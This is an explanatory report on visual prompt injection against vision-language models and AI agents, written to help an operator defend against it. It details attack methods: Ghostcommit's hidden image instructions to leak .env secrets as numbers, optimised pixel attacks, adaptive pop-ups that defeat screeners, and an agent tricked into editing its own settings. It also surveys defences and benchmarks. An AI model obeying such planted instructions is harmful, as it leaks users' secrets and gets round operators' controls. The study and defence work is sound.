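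In a study they describe on Cisco's blog, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues found a fairly clear letter-size threshold for reading. When letters were six pixels tall, success ranged from 0.3 to 24 per cent, depending on the model. It rose quickly up to about ten pixels and then levelled off. The invoice's small print is above that threshold on Anthropic's standard tier and below it at OpenAI's "low" setting, but an attacker can use larger letters.

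Pictures of text were less effective than typed text against GPT-4o (7.7 per cent compared with 35.6, with letters 20 pixels tall) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (16.4 compared with 46.6). Against Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, pictures and typed text worked about equally well once the text in the pictures was readable. A safety test that uses only typed prompts therefore doesn't predict how a model will respond to pictures.

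The Cisco researchers also suggest a warning signal that takes little compute. A separate model converts an image and a piece of text into vectors, and the closer the vectors are, the more likely a VLM is to act on the text in the image. The correlation between distance and attack success was strong, from −0.71 to −0.93 across font sizes. But the distance mainly measures how legible the text is. An operator also needs a list of known hostile texts to compare with each image, and a new wording may not be close to any of them.

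### Tests on medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether an instruction could make a model overlook cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. The injected instruction was to name the organ but describe it as healthy. The researchers put it in the text prompt, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before. In the images, they used clear, low-contrast and tiny lettering.

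A doctor checked whether each answer reported the lesion. The attack success rate is the increase in missed lesions over the same model's rate without an injection:

| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

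Subtracting the miss rate without an attack matters because these models often missed the cancer anyway. The table combines typed and pictured instructions, so the separate results for lettering are more useful for isolating the visual attack. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, low-contrast and tiny text did about as much harm as large, clear text. Low contrast reduced the lesion miss rate from 69 to 14 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and from 58 to 33 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because those models often couldn't read the text.

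The study has few patients, and all four models date from 2024. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 100 surgical video clips and some newer models. When misleading text stayed on screen throughout the clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80 to 50 per cent and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 65 to 24 per cent. Text that appeared only near the start lowered Gemini's accuracy by nine percentage points.

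In one part of that study, the researchers overlaid a false report of no bleeding on clips where bleeding was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the bleeding in all ten clips without the overlay and in 77 per cent of attempts with it. Its accuracy was 93 per cent when the researchers made the text less conspicuous by making it look like ordinary device information. Both versions reduced o4-mini's accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent. The overlay contained no command, so a filter that looks for commands would have passed it.

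### Pixel changes with no readable text

An attacker can also influence a model without writing anything. A program starts with an ordinary picture *x* and a desired answer *y\**, then searches for a small change δ to the pixels that makes that answer more likely:

minimise L(D(T(p) ⊕ I(x + δ)), y\*), with no pixel changed by more than ε

L measures how far the model's answer is from the desired one, and ε limits how visible the change can be. The program needs the model's weights to calculate which way to adjust each pixel. It repeats the adjustment many times with different questions, so that the picture still works when a user asks a new one.

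In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang and colleagues used this method to change the slant of an answer while keeping it relevant to the picture. The same stock chart could lead a model to describe a price drop as a buying opportunity or as a reason to sell. They tested 15 pictures with new questions on three open models. The table shows how often the answers met the attacker's goal, before and after the change to the pixels:

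| Attacker's goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Advertisement | 0% → 51% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 49% |
| Attacker's web link | 0% → 22% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 31% |

About 96 per cent of the answers were still relevant to the picture and the question, so users would have little reason to be suspicious. The attack transferred to some other open models but not convincingly to GPT-4o, which gave answers with a positive tone 23 per cent of the time for pictures made for MiniGPT-4 and 28 per cent of the time for unaltered pictures.

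Later work has made closed models easier to attack. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) develop their attack on public image encoders, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They combine a very faint overlay of the target text with pixel changes, and adjust both until the public encoders represent the picture much as they represent the text. If the commercial model's encoder is similar enough, it will misread the picture in the same way. Ding and colleagues report that this works much better than earlier methods on models including GPT-4o and GPT-5.

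A high success rate for pixel attacks may not mean that the attacker got the intended answer. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that the rates of 60 to 80 per cent in many studies combine answers that were disturbed with answers that contain the attacker's chosen content. The distinction matters to the insurer because a planted approval costs money, while a garbled summary wastes an employee's time.

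### Screening with OCR and a text classifier

The simplest screen runs OCR on the image and passes the words to a classifier trained on known injections. It takes little compute and should catch plainly printed text such as "ignore your instructions". It can't catch pixel changes, which contain no words, and it misses text that the VLM can read but the OCR software can't.

This gap exists because OCR software and VLMs read differently. OCR software first looks for areas that resemble lines of text, then recognises the characters, and often discards those it is unsure of. Faint, slanted or partly covered writing can fail at any of these steps. A VLM can read text without a clean line of characters because it combines weak evidence from the whole image with its knowledge of which words are likely, much as GPT-4o worked out EasyOCR's garbled words in the tests on medical scans. DeepKeep reports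 the same gap for injections, where VLMs read distorted text that OCR-based scanners missed.

Conversely, OCR on a full-size page can read tiny print that becomes illegible when the page is scaled down for the model. This is less dangerous, because the model can't follow illegible instructions, but it may cause false alarms.

An operator could look for hidden instructions by asking a VLM to transcribe everything on the page and flagging words that the OCR software did not find. The transcribing model should have no tools and no access to other data, since it may follow any instructions in the text instead of copying them.

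Even with perfect OCR, the classifier would not have enough context. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for web agents, found that text-based detectors missed almost all the hostile text in pop-ups. GPT-4o caught 75 per cent when asked to inspect the screenshots. The best text-based detectors did better than the image-based ones against another attack, in which the injected text was designed to match the look of the page. The image-based detectors caught only 12 to 29 per cent of attacks that used near-invisible pixel changes.

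### A second model as the screener

A VLM used as a screener can consider the words, the layout and the rest of the page together. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares one model trained for this job with four general models that received only written instructions. All of them judged full-page screenshots. The detection rates below follow from the published accuracy, F1 and false-alarm figures:

| Screener | Attacks detected | Harmless pages flagged |
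|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained for the task) | About 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | About 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | About 25% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | About 23% | 12.5% |

The general models are all small and inexpensive, and larger models may do better. GPT-5.4 nano had an F1 of 78 on its best text version of the pages but only 38 on screenshots. An operator who has tested a screener only on text therefore knows little about how it handles images.

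Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table would burden an insurer. Suppose ten of 10,000 invoices contain an injection. The trained screener would catch about nine and also flag about 607 harmless invoices, so only about one flag in 68 would be correct.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the harmless examples in the test. *MPIDetector* (2026) describes a screener that judges the intent behind an image's content, and reports that it effectively eliminated false alarms on images. But the harmless images came from Yoga-82, a collection of yoga photographs, and from another public source. The screener may still raise false alarms on harmless images that contain instructions, such as an invoice with payment instructions.

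Hidden instructions can also mislead a model that is screening for them. Clusmann and colleagues asked a second copy of each model to check the first copy's answer and search the image for malicious content. This didn't solve the problem for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Adding a reminder to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent, but didn't protect the other three models.

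### When the attacker knows about the screen

Most published detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade the screen. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let the attacker adapt to the screen. They added pop-ups to copies of ten websites. The pop-ups made ordinary requests, such as asking visitors to sign in again or prove they were human, and their buttons led to a fake login page, a permission request or a download. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into the login form, granted the permission or requested the file before the screen raised an alarm.

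For the adaptive version, a language model received a description of the screen and its feedback, but no access to its code or weights. It had up to ten tries to redesign each pop-up. The table gives the attack success rate for an agent that sees both the screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, followed by the rate for one that sees only the screenshot:

| Screen | Fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
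|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% / 92.0% | – |
| Classifier on the page's text | 89.3% / – | 94.3% / – |
| LLaVA-1.5, asked to detect injections | 89.3% / 92.0% | 95.9% / 95.9% |
| WARD-2B, a VLM trained as a screener | 87.0% / 91.5% | 92.0% / 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, OCR with image statistics | 15.9% / 24.3% | 80.6% / 78.3% |

The text classifier and LLaVA raised no alarms on the fixed pop-ups. SnapGuard appeared to do far better, but nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, not its words. Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could change the page's appearance. *SnapGuard* (2026), the paper that introduced the method, sets it to flag 5 per cent of harmless images, but that setting gives no assurance that it will catch redesigned attacks.

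Warnings in the agent's own instructions did no better. Between 89 and 99 per cent of the fixed attacks still succeeded with three published warnings against pop-ups and injected text.

The high rates are partly due to the agent, a small open model called Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger agent might refuse more often. The pop-ups are also hard to detect because nothing visible in them is malicious. Several of the same screens reduced the success rate of older pop-ups, which openly stated the attacker's aim, to almost zero. A screen that stops crude attacks can therefore still do little to stop an attacker who has studied it.

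### Altering the image or its tokens

A system can alter every image in the hope of breaking any attack, without deciding whether the image is hostile. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail, including some of the optimised pixel changes. On MiniGPT-4, it cut the success rate of the positive-tone attack from 44 to 23 per cent, close to the 18 per cent for unaltered pictures. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a visible patch, which survives compression better, the attack succeeded 52 per cent of the time despite JPEG compression.

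*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) also tests JPEG compression, along with shrinking and re-enlarging the image, running OCR first, and telling the model to treat the image as data. It optimised the attack images only against models without these defences, so its results don't cover an attacker who expects the defences. Compression is also a poor defence against written instructions, because if it leaves the invoice's prices legible, it will probably leave an injected sentence legible too.

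In May 2026, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, proposed suppressing suspicious visual tokens inside the model. They had replaced short runs of tokens from an attacked image with zeros, one position at a time. At most positions the attack still worked, but at a few it collapsed. The attack therefore depended on a small number of tokens, and their method, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), tries to find them with a score for each token:

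sⱼ = ‖∇ₑⱼ ‖h₁‖‖

Here eⱼ is the *j*-th visual token, and h₁ is the model's last internal vector before it writes the first word of its answer. The score is high if a slight change to the token would strongly change the length of h₁. GTM sets the highest-scoring tokens to zero before the model answers.

The best comparison of these methods comes from Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, who tested GTM with 5 per cent of the tokens masked. They also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses an image-generating model to remove it, and their own method, AVERT. The table gives the range across four open models:

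| Defence | Pixel attacks that still succeeded | Usefulness retained on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1–90.1% | 100% |
| DiffPure | 0.0% | 67.5–89.3% |
| GTM | 0.1–1.8% | 80.3–95.4% |
| AVERT | 0.1–0.6% | 96.2–98.5% |

DiffPure and GTM alter every image, so they have no false-alarm rate, and their drawback is lost usefulness instead. DiffPure erases fine text and did the most damage on documents, charts and web pages, so it is a bad choice for invoices. GTM carries a similar risk because the tokens that most influence a correct answer may be the ones that show the amount due.

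AVERT alters only answers that look suspicious. It removes whatever distinguishes an image's internal signals from those of ordinary images, then checks whether the original answer has become much less likely. It also checks whether the answer would be just as likely if the user had asked something unrelated, such as the capital of France. In development tests it flagged 99.5 per cent of successful injections and 5.2 per cent of clean answers.

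Those attackers knew the model but not the defence. In a smaller test on one model, Nguyen and colleagues let the attacker design images to survive AVERT's removal step, and 23 to 26 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 75 to 84 per cent without AVERT. When the attacker also tried to avoid both checks, the attack rarely worked even on an undefended model. This is the most encouraging result against an informed attacker, but the test used only a few dozen images.

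Like token masking for private data, GTM and AVERT work only if the operator runs the model itself. They also target pixel changes, and are unlikely to treat a clearly printed instruction as an anomaly because such text is normal content for a document model.

### Telling a sign from an order

A clinic's invoice might say "Pay within 30 days" at the bottom and "approve this claim" across the photograph. Both are explicit instructions, but the clinic wrote the first for whoever pays the bill, and the model should report it as part of the invoice's contents. Somebody aimed the second at the insurer's software. A screen that checks only whether text contains an instruction has to flag both or pass both.

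In the pop-up benchmark, Zhang and colleagues retrained the screen WARD-2B on their attack pages, and afterwards none of the fixed attacks succeeded. But the retrained screen also flagged 38.9 per cent of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7 per cent for the other, compared with 1.1 per cent before. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Real and fake sign-in requests can look identical, and the difference is where the button leads, which a screenshot doesn't show.

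Judging purpose is better in principle but also difficult. The same study tested DeAction, which checks whether each action an agent proposes fits the user's task. For the agent that received the list of page elements, DeAction cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 89.3 to 70.4 per cent but gave false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs. For the screenshot-only agent, it cut the rate from 92.0 to 60.9 per cent, with five false alarms in 60 runs, but adapted attacks raised the rate back to 88.3 per cent.

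An invoice screener has a narrower job than a web agent's, which should make purpose easier to judge. The insurer can give it the employee's request, the sender and the type of document, and ask it to transcribe any text that fits one of these descriptions:

- It addresses software or an AI model instead of the patient, the payer or the insurer's staff.
- It asks for an action or a conclusion that the employee did not request.
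- It states a result that the insurer should reach from its own records, such as "claim already verified".

The last item covers false statements that contain no instruction, like the one in the surgical videos. The screener can't tell from the picture whether such a statement is true, so the insurer has to check it against the claim file.

For doubtful pages, the insurer can also black out the suspicious text and ask the original question again. This borrows AVERT's idea of testing whether an answer depends on the suspicious content, without access to the model's internals. If covering a sentence in a photograph switches the recommendation between "reject" and "approve", an employee should read the page before anyone pays the claim.

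## Limiting what an agent can do after reading a hostile image

No screen catches every hostile image, so the insurer has to assume that some will reach its model. The harm then depends on what the agent can read, what it can change and where it can send data.

Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents the theft. Other harms don't require all three, so an agent that can't send anything could still approve a false claim or delete a file.

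### How a picture led coding assistants to expose secrets

Software developers keep a project's code in a shared repository. Anyone who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which maintainers review before merging. They often use an AI tool to help with the review. Developers usually keep passwords and access keys out of the repository, in a file called .env on their own computers.

In July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack that steals this file. Their own report is called *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.* NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how the attack, named Ghostcommit, works:

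1. The attacker submits a pull request with a picture and a text file of coding conventions, which AI assistants consult when they work on the project. The text file looks harmless and refers to the picture.
2. The picture contains written instructions to copy the contents of .env into the code as a list of numbers. Nobody opens it, and the maintainers merge the request.
3. Some time later, a developer asks an assistant for a routine piece of code. The assistant reads the conventions, opens the picture and follows the instructions.
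4. The developer publishes the new code with the numbers in it. The attacker downloads it and turns the numbers back into text.

In the Russian news report *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта*, Antipov (2026) describes a trial in which the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Sonnet, wrote 311 numbers into the code. When decoded, the numbers matched the .env file exactly.

The attack could work only if the review ignored images. CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, skips images by default and gave no warning even when the image contained the words "malicious prompt injection". Careless review seems to be common. Chattopadhyay and Ediga examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 active public repositories and found that 73 per cent of those merged had received no substantive review from a person or a program.

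The assistant also needed access to both the picture and .env, and the attacker needed access to the published code. The theft also had to get past secret scanners, programs that search code for passwords but don't detect a password written as a list of numbers.

The coding tool mattered more than the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) attributes this to the harness, the software around a model that controls which files it loads and which rules it follows. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini and GPT-5.5 also leaked them in Cursor and Antigravity, while every model tested in Claude Code refused.

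The refusals are encouraging, but they depended on the model's judgement. In Claude Code, Sonnet read the planted instructions and declined to follow them, but different wording might have persuaded it. In another trial, according to Antipov, Claude Opus wrote the secret into the code before it recognised the trick and deleted the numbers. If an assistant can't open .env at all, it can't copy secrets from that file, even if planted instructions persuade it to try.

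Chattopadhyay and Ediga also built a reviewer that inspects images. On 80 new pull requests, it caught every attack hidden in an image and missed one other attack. It raised no false alarms on 30 harmless requests, but with so few requests, its actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

### Why agents that work from screenshots are more exposed

A coding assistant may work all day without opening a picture. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots takes in a new one at every step. *SnapGuard* describes such an agent as a function that chooses each action:

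aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)

Here p is the user's request together with the operator's instructions, hₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, and xₜ is the current screenshot. The model π uses these to choose the next action aₜ, such as a click. The screenshot includes every advert, pop-up and user comment on the screen, so anyone who can place something there can influence the action. A hostile advert can also influence later actions after it has left the screen, because the screenshot containing it remains in the history.

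*MIRAGE* (2026) studies attackers who control only one bounded region of a page. They can do this without breaking into the website, for example by buying an advertising slot, writing a product page as a seller, or sending an email.

A browser agent also weakens the protection of the same-origin policy, the browser rule that normally stops one website from reading another's data. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, point out that this rule doesn't help when an agent acts with the user's access to every site they are signed in to. An instruction in a Reddit comment could lead the agent to the user's bank or email.

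In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, a browser company, published their tests of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. They hid instructions in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model followed the hidden instructions, using its browser tools. Comet's code isn't public, so they couldn't tell whether it used OCR to extract the text.

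Another AI browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted visible ones. Even without a request for a summary, Fellou sent a page's content to its model whenever the user asked it to go to a website, and instructions on the page could then override the user's request.

Brave has a commercial interest in these results because it is developing its own browser agent, as Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security*. The demonstrations also don't include success rates. But Trail of Bits also found Comet vulnerable in a separate audit, which identified four injection techniques that could extract private data from a user's Gmail account.

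### What the benchmarks found

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 306 web pages that imitated Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and a messaging service. Each page contained a visible instruction in a pop-up, a message or an email. The user asked for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, while the planted instruction might tell the agent to find a file of bank details and copy it into a form.

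Some of the agents could control a whole computer, including its files, while others could use only a browser. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful task, as judged by a majority of three language models. Their verdicts on completion were 95 per cent accurate when compared with human labels. The table gives the average success rate over three runs for five of the eight agents:

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messages | Email |
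|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates of the whole-computer agents to Anthropic's training and an extra layer of protection in its software. But the two kinds of agent had different tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable. On the messaging pages the pattern was reversed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with Anthropic's protections than without them.

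The user's own request also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 96.67 per cent of cases when it had to reply to emails, compared with 16.67 per cent when it only had to summarise them. Sending a file is more plausible as part of a task that already involves writing messages, and an agent doing such a task also has the tools to leak information.

All these models are old. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports much better results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model faced 16 browser attacks of eight types, and none succeeded. The count excludes a banking task on which each model had stopped working once. Another 40 attacks, which changed the page by rewriting labels and pre-filling fields, also failed.

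Zero successes in 16 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17 per cent, and zero in 40 with up to about 7 per cent. People wrote these attacks by hand, and a program that keeps revising an attack may succeed more often.

Zhang and colleagues tested that kind of attacker in their pop-up benchmark, where redesigned pop-ups defeated most screens. They then tried the same pop-ups, unchanged, on two other models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The attacks succeeded in 84 to 95 per cent of runs on average, depending on the model and the type of agent. An attacker who can't experiment on the insurer's agent could therefore practise on a free model first.

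All three models in that benchmark are small, so its results don't contradict the zeros for Claude and GPT-5.4. An insurer that uses a leading model is probably much better protected against a crude attack. It should be less confident about stopping an attacker who keeps revising the attack, and should choose its other controls with that attacker in mind.

### Removing the tool

The strongest control is to withhold any tool the task doesn't need. An agent without a tool for paying claims can't pay one, whatever instructions an image contains. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, some pop-ups started a download with a single click, and the undefended browser agent clicked in all 180 runs. Blocking downloads in the browser would have prevented all of these downloads, even if the pop-ups weren't recognised as hostile.

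Companies can also limit what an agent can read. After Ghostcommit, Malwarebytes advised companies to restrict their coding agents' access to secrets. The insurer could give its agent the file for one claim at a time instead of the whole database. A successful injection would then expose at most one patient's records.

Restricting an agent means somebody else has to do the work it no longer can. If an employee pays every claim, the insurer saves only the time spent reading invoices. As a compromise, the insurer can let the agent pay small amounts to bank accounts already on file, with a daily cap, which limits the possible loss but doesn't prevent it.

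This control fails if another tool can do the same job. An agent without an email tool can still send data if it can run commands on a computer with internet access. An agent may also be able to restore its own permissions. Willison's list of vulnerabilities from August 2025 includes one in Amp, a coding agent. An attacker could trick Amp into editing its own settings to enable new commands. Amp's developers fixed this, but any operator should keep an agent's settings where the agent can't change them.

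### Separating reading from acting

If the task requires both untrusted images and powerful tools, the insurer can split it between two programs:

1. A reading model receives the page image. It has no tools and can only fill in a fixed form with the claim number, treatment code, date and amount.
2. An ordinary program rejects any value of the wrong type and compares the rest with the claim file.
3. The part that acts, whether a second model or ordinary code, receives the checked form and never sees the page.

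An instruction in the photograph can still mislead the reading model, but it can reach the payment tool only through the form. An amount from 0.00 to 9,999.99 can take a million values. An attacker might be able to get a wrong amount entered, but can't fit an instruction like "send me the other patients' records" into that field.

The attacker can still cause harm by changing a value, so the insurer has to check each important value against a source the sender doesn't control. For example, it should take the bank account from its own records, not from the invoice. If the form has a comments box that the acting model reads, an instruction planted in the image can also reach the model that way. The acting model shouldn't ask the reading model what to do next, because the attacker could then control its actions through the image.

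The insurer loses flexibility. The form has no place for a handwritten explanation of an unusual treatment, so an employee has to deal with such claims.

Separation is much harder for agents that work from screenshots, because they must use the same untrusted picture to decide where to click. The insurer can often avoid the problem by connecting the acting program directly to its claims system. For websites that offer no such connection, Chaikin and Sahib recommend isolating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. An agent in a separate browser, signed in to only one site, can't reach the user's bank or email through accounts that are open elsewhere.

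### Limiting destinations

An operator can also restrict where the agent sends data, for instance by letting it contact only the claims system and the insurer's mail server. Software outside the model has to enforce this restriction, since a planted instruction could cause the model to ignore a rule in its prompt. The restriction blocks the simplest theft, in which the agent sends records to an address in the image, but it does not prevent harm inside the permitted systems, such as a false approval.

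The list has to cover every route by which data can leave. Willison's collection includes several in Devin, another coding agent, such as its browser, its command line and the pictures in its answers. To display a picture from another website, a program requests it from an address, and an attacker who controls that website can read any data written into the address. Devin also had a tool that could open its computer to connections from the internet.

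An attacker may also be able to read an approved destination. In Ghostcommit, the secrets went into the project's own repository, where the assistant was supposed to write. Approved destinations can expose data even without an attacker. Ticong (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub*, reports that the firm Glow Labs found 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organisations after coding agents had used public workarounds to share screenshots. Most software companies have to let their agents use GitHub, so a rule that specifies only the website would not have prevented this. The rule also has to specify the permitted repository or account.

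A strict list of permitted systems suits an agent that processes invoices, because it needs the same few systems every day, but it would rule out most of the work of an agent that researches new suppliers.

### Asking the user before sensitive actions

A confirmation prompt makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it makes a payment, sends a message or deletes data. This can block an attack that has passed screening and misled the model, provided the person notices that something is wrong.

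People who see many such prompts tend to approve them all. Suppose the insurer processes 10,000 invoices a night, ten of them hostile, and asks an employee to confirm every payment. The employee would see 999 harmless requests for each hostile one, and at 20 seconds each, the confirmations would take about 56 hours. If the system asked only about payments to new bank accounts or for unusual amounts, say 200 a night, the work would take a little over an hour, and each request would be more likely to deserve attention.

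OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and argued that everyone needs to understand how to use the technology responsibly. Willison doubts that educating users will work, because the average user never really learned to avoid viruses. He notes that mobile phones have had more success by tightly restricting what software can do, which is an argument for putting the stricter controls first.

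Even a careful person can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt describes it badly. In the pop-up benchmark, a button labelled "Continue" could start a download or lead to a fake login page, so the question "May I click Continue?" would give the person no reason to refuse. The prompt should state the actual file, website, recipient or amount, and ordinary software should supply those details because a misled model may describe the action wrongly. The developer in Ghostcommit could have stopped the theft before publishing the code, but the list of 311 numbers didn't look like a password file.

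Sometimes the approval prompt never appears. Trail of Bits bypassed the human approval step on three agent platforms and ran its own commands on them. In the Gemini CLI calendar theft, the connection's default settings allowed every action without a prompt. An operator therefore has to check that the prompt appears for each sensitive tool, including tools added later.

### Training the model to ignore planted orders

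Of these controls, training restricts the agent's work least, since the agent keeps all its tools and the user sees no extra prompts. It is also the only one that the insurer can't install itself if it uses a commercial model. In that case, the insurer can only choose a model that resists injections well.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* offers some evidence that this resistance comes from training. It compares four versions of an agent's instructions, including one that encouraged the agent to follow directions on web pages. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack under all four versions, in 24 runs each, and still completed the user's tasks. The paper concludes that the resistance is in the model's weights. But because every attack failed, the experiment can't show whether better instructions would help against a stronger one.

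Results from weaker models suggest that warnings in an agent's instructions wouldn't help much. When Cao and colleagues added one, the attack success rate fell for some combinations of model and website and rose for others.

Showing a model examples of good behaviour can work better, but mainly for attacks like those in the examples. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents four worked examples, which included refusing to enter a password. For the agent that saw only screenshots, this cut the success rate of fixed pop-ups from 92.0 to 36.9 per cent, but redesigned pop-ups raised it to 69.8 per cent. The rate was then lowest, at 46.7 per cent, on the fake login pages, which the examples had covered.

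Developers report their own prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents published with a new model. A card may give a single score that combines instructions in ordinary text with instructions in pictures or on a screen, although models can respond very differently to the two, as the Cisco researchers found when they compared typed prompts with pictures of text. A score measured with the developer's extra safeguards switched on may also not apply to a customer who reaches the model through another company's software. The insurer should look for a separate result for images or screenshots, measured with the same safeguards it will have. If the card doesn't give one, the insurer can't use the card's score to justify giving the agent another tool.

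## Moderating pictures that contain words

An operator has to decide what its own users may upload, as well as defend against strangers who plant instructions in images to misuse its model. Suppose the clinic opens an online help desk where patients can send pictures to its staff and to an AI assistant. It wants to block threats and abuse, some of which will be words inside a picture, such as a screenshot of a message or a photograph with a caption.

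### Three ways to judge a picture

A picture-only classifier takes the pixels and returns a score for each forbidden category, such as nudity or gore. It is fast and doesn't depend on language, but it doesn't interpret words, so it will probably score a photograph of a written threat about the same as a photograph of a shopping list.

An OCR-first filter extracts the words and passes them to a text classifier. The clinic can reuse the filter it already has for typed messages, and a reviewer can see which words caused a flag. But any OCR errors carry through to the classifier, and the filter can't assess a picture without words.

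A joint classifier, usually a VLM, processes the picture and the words together. It costs more to run, but it can handle meaning that comes only from the combination. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives two mild examples. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over one of a skunk. "Look how many people love you" becomes unkind over a picture of a tumbleweed.

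Running the two simpler filters side by side and adding their scores doesn't solve this. Suppose the sentence about smell scores s₁, the sentence about love s₂, the skunk p₁ and the tumbleweed p₂, and the filter blocks any total above t. To block both insults, it needs

s₁ + p₁ > t and s₂ + p₂ > t

If the sentences swap pictures, the results are odd but harmless, so the filter also needs

s₁ + p₂ ≤ t and s₂ + p₁ ≤ t

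No choice of scores can satisfy both lines, because the first requires the four scores to add up to more than 2t and the second requires the same four to add up to at most 2t.

### The Hateful Memes challenge

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a benchmark of 10,000 memes for this problem. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States, and annotators recreated suitable memes on licensed stock photographs. When annotators rated a meme hateful, they looked for the smallest change to its picture or caption that would make it harmless, and the benchmark includes those changed versions. A model that merely associates a word or kind of picture with hate will therefore often misclassify one of the two versions.

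Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent:

| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 84.7% |
| Model that used the picture alone | 52.7% |
| Model that used the text alone | 62.8% |
| Average of a picture score and a text score | 63.2% |
| Best joint model | 69.5% |

Averaging the two scores barely improved on using text alone, as expected from the argument about adding scores. In *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, Velioglu and Rose (2020) report coming third of 3,173 participants in the competition that followed, which used new test memes. Their accuracy was 76.5 per cent and their AUROC was 0.811. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random hateful meme higher than a random harmless one.

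Some recent results are lower, but they come from small models or models not trained for the task. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) reached an AUROC of 0.66 by training only 350,000 parameters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested general VLMs with instructions alone and with a few examples added. The best, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 of about 0.6 on hateful memes with or without the examples. Qwen2-7B correctly described the contents of a meme about a "family trip in Mexico" but missed its cruel irony.

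GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and today's leading models would probably do much better. But a high score would be weaker evidence than it was in 2020, because the memes have been public for six years and a new model may have seen them in training.

### What the main moderation models check

Llama Guard is Meta's line of open moderation models. Llama Guard 4, the latest version described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, reads a user's message and picture together. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the content violates. The 14 default categories include violent crimes, hate, privacy and self-harm, and an operator can rewrite their descriptions.

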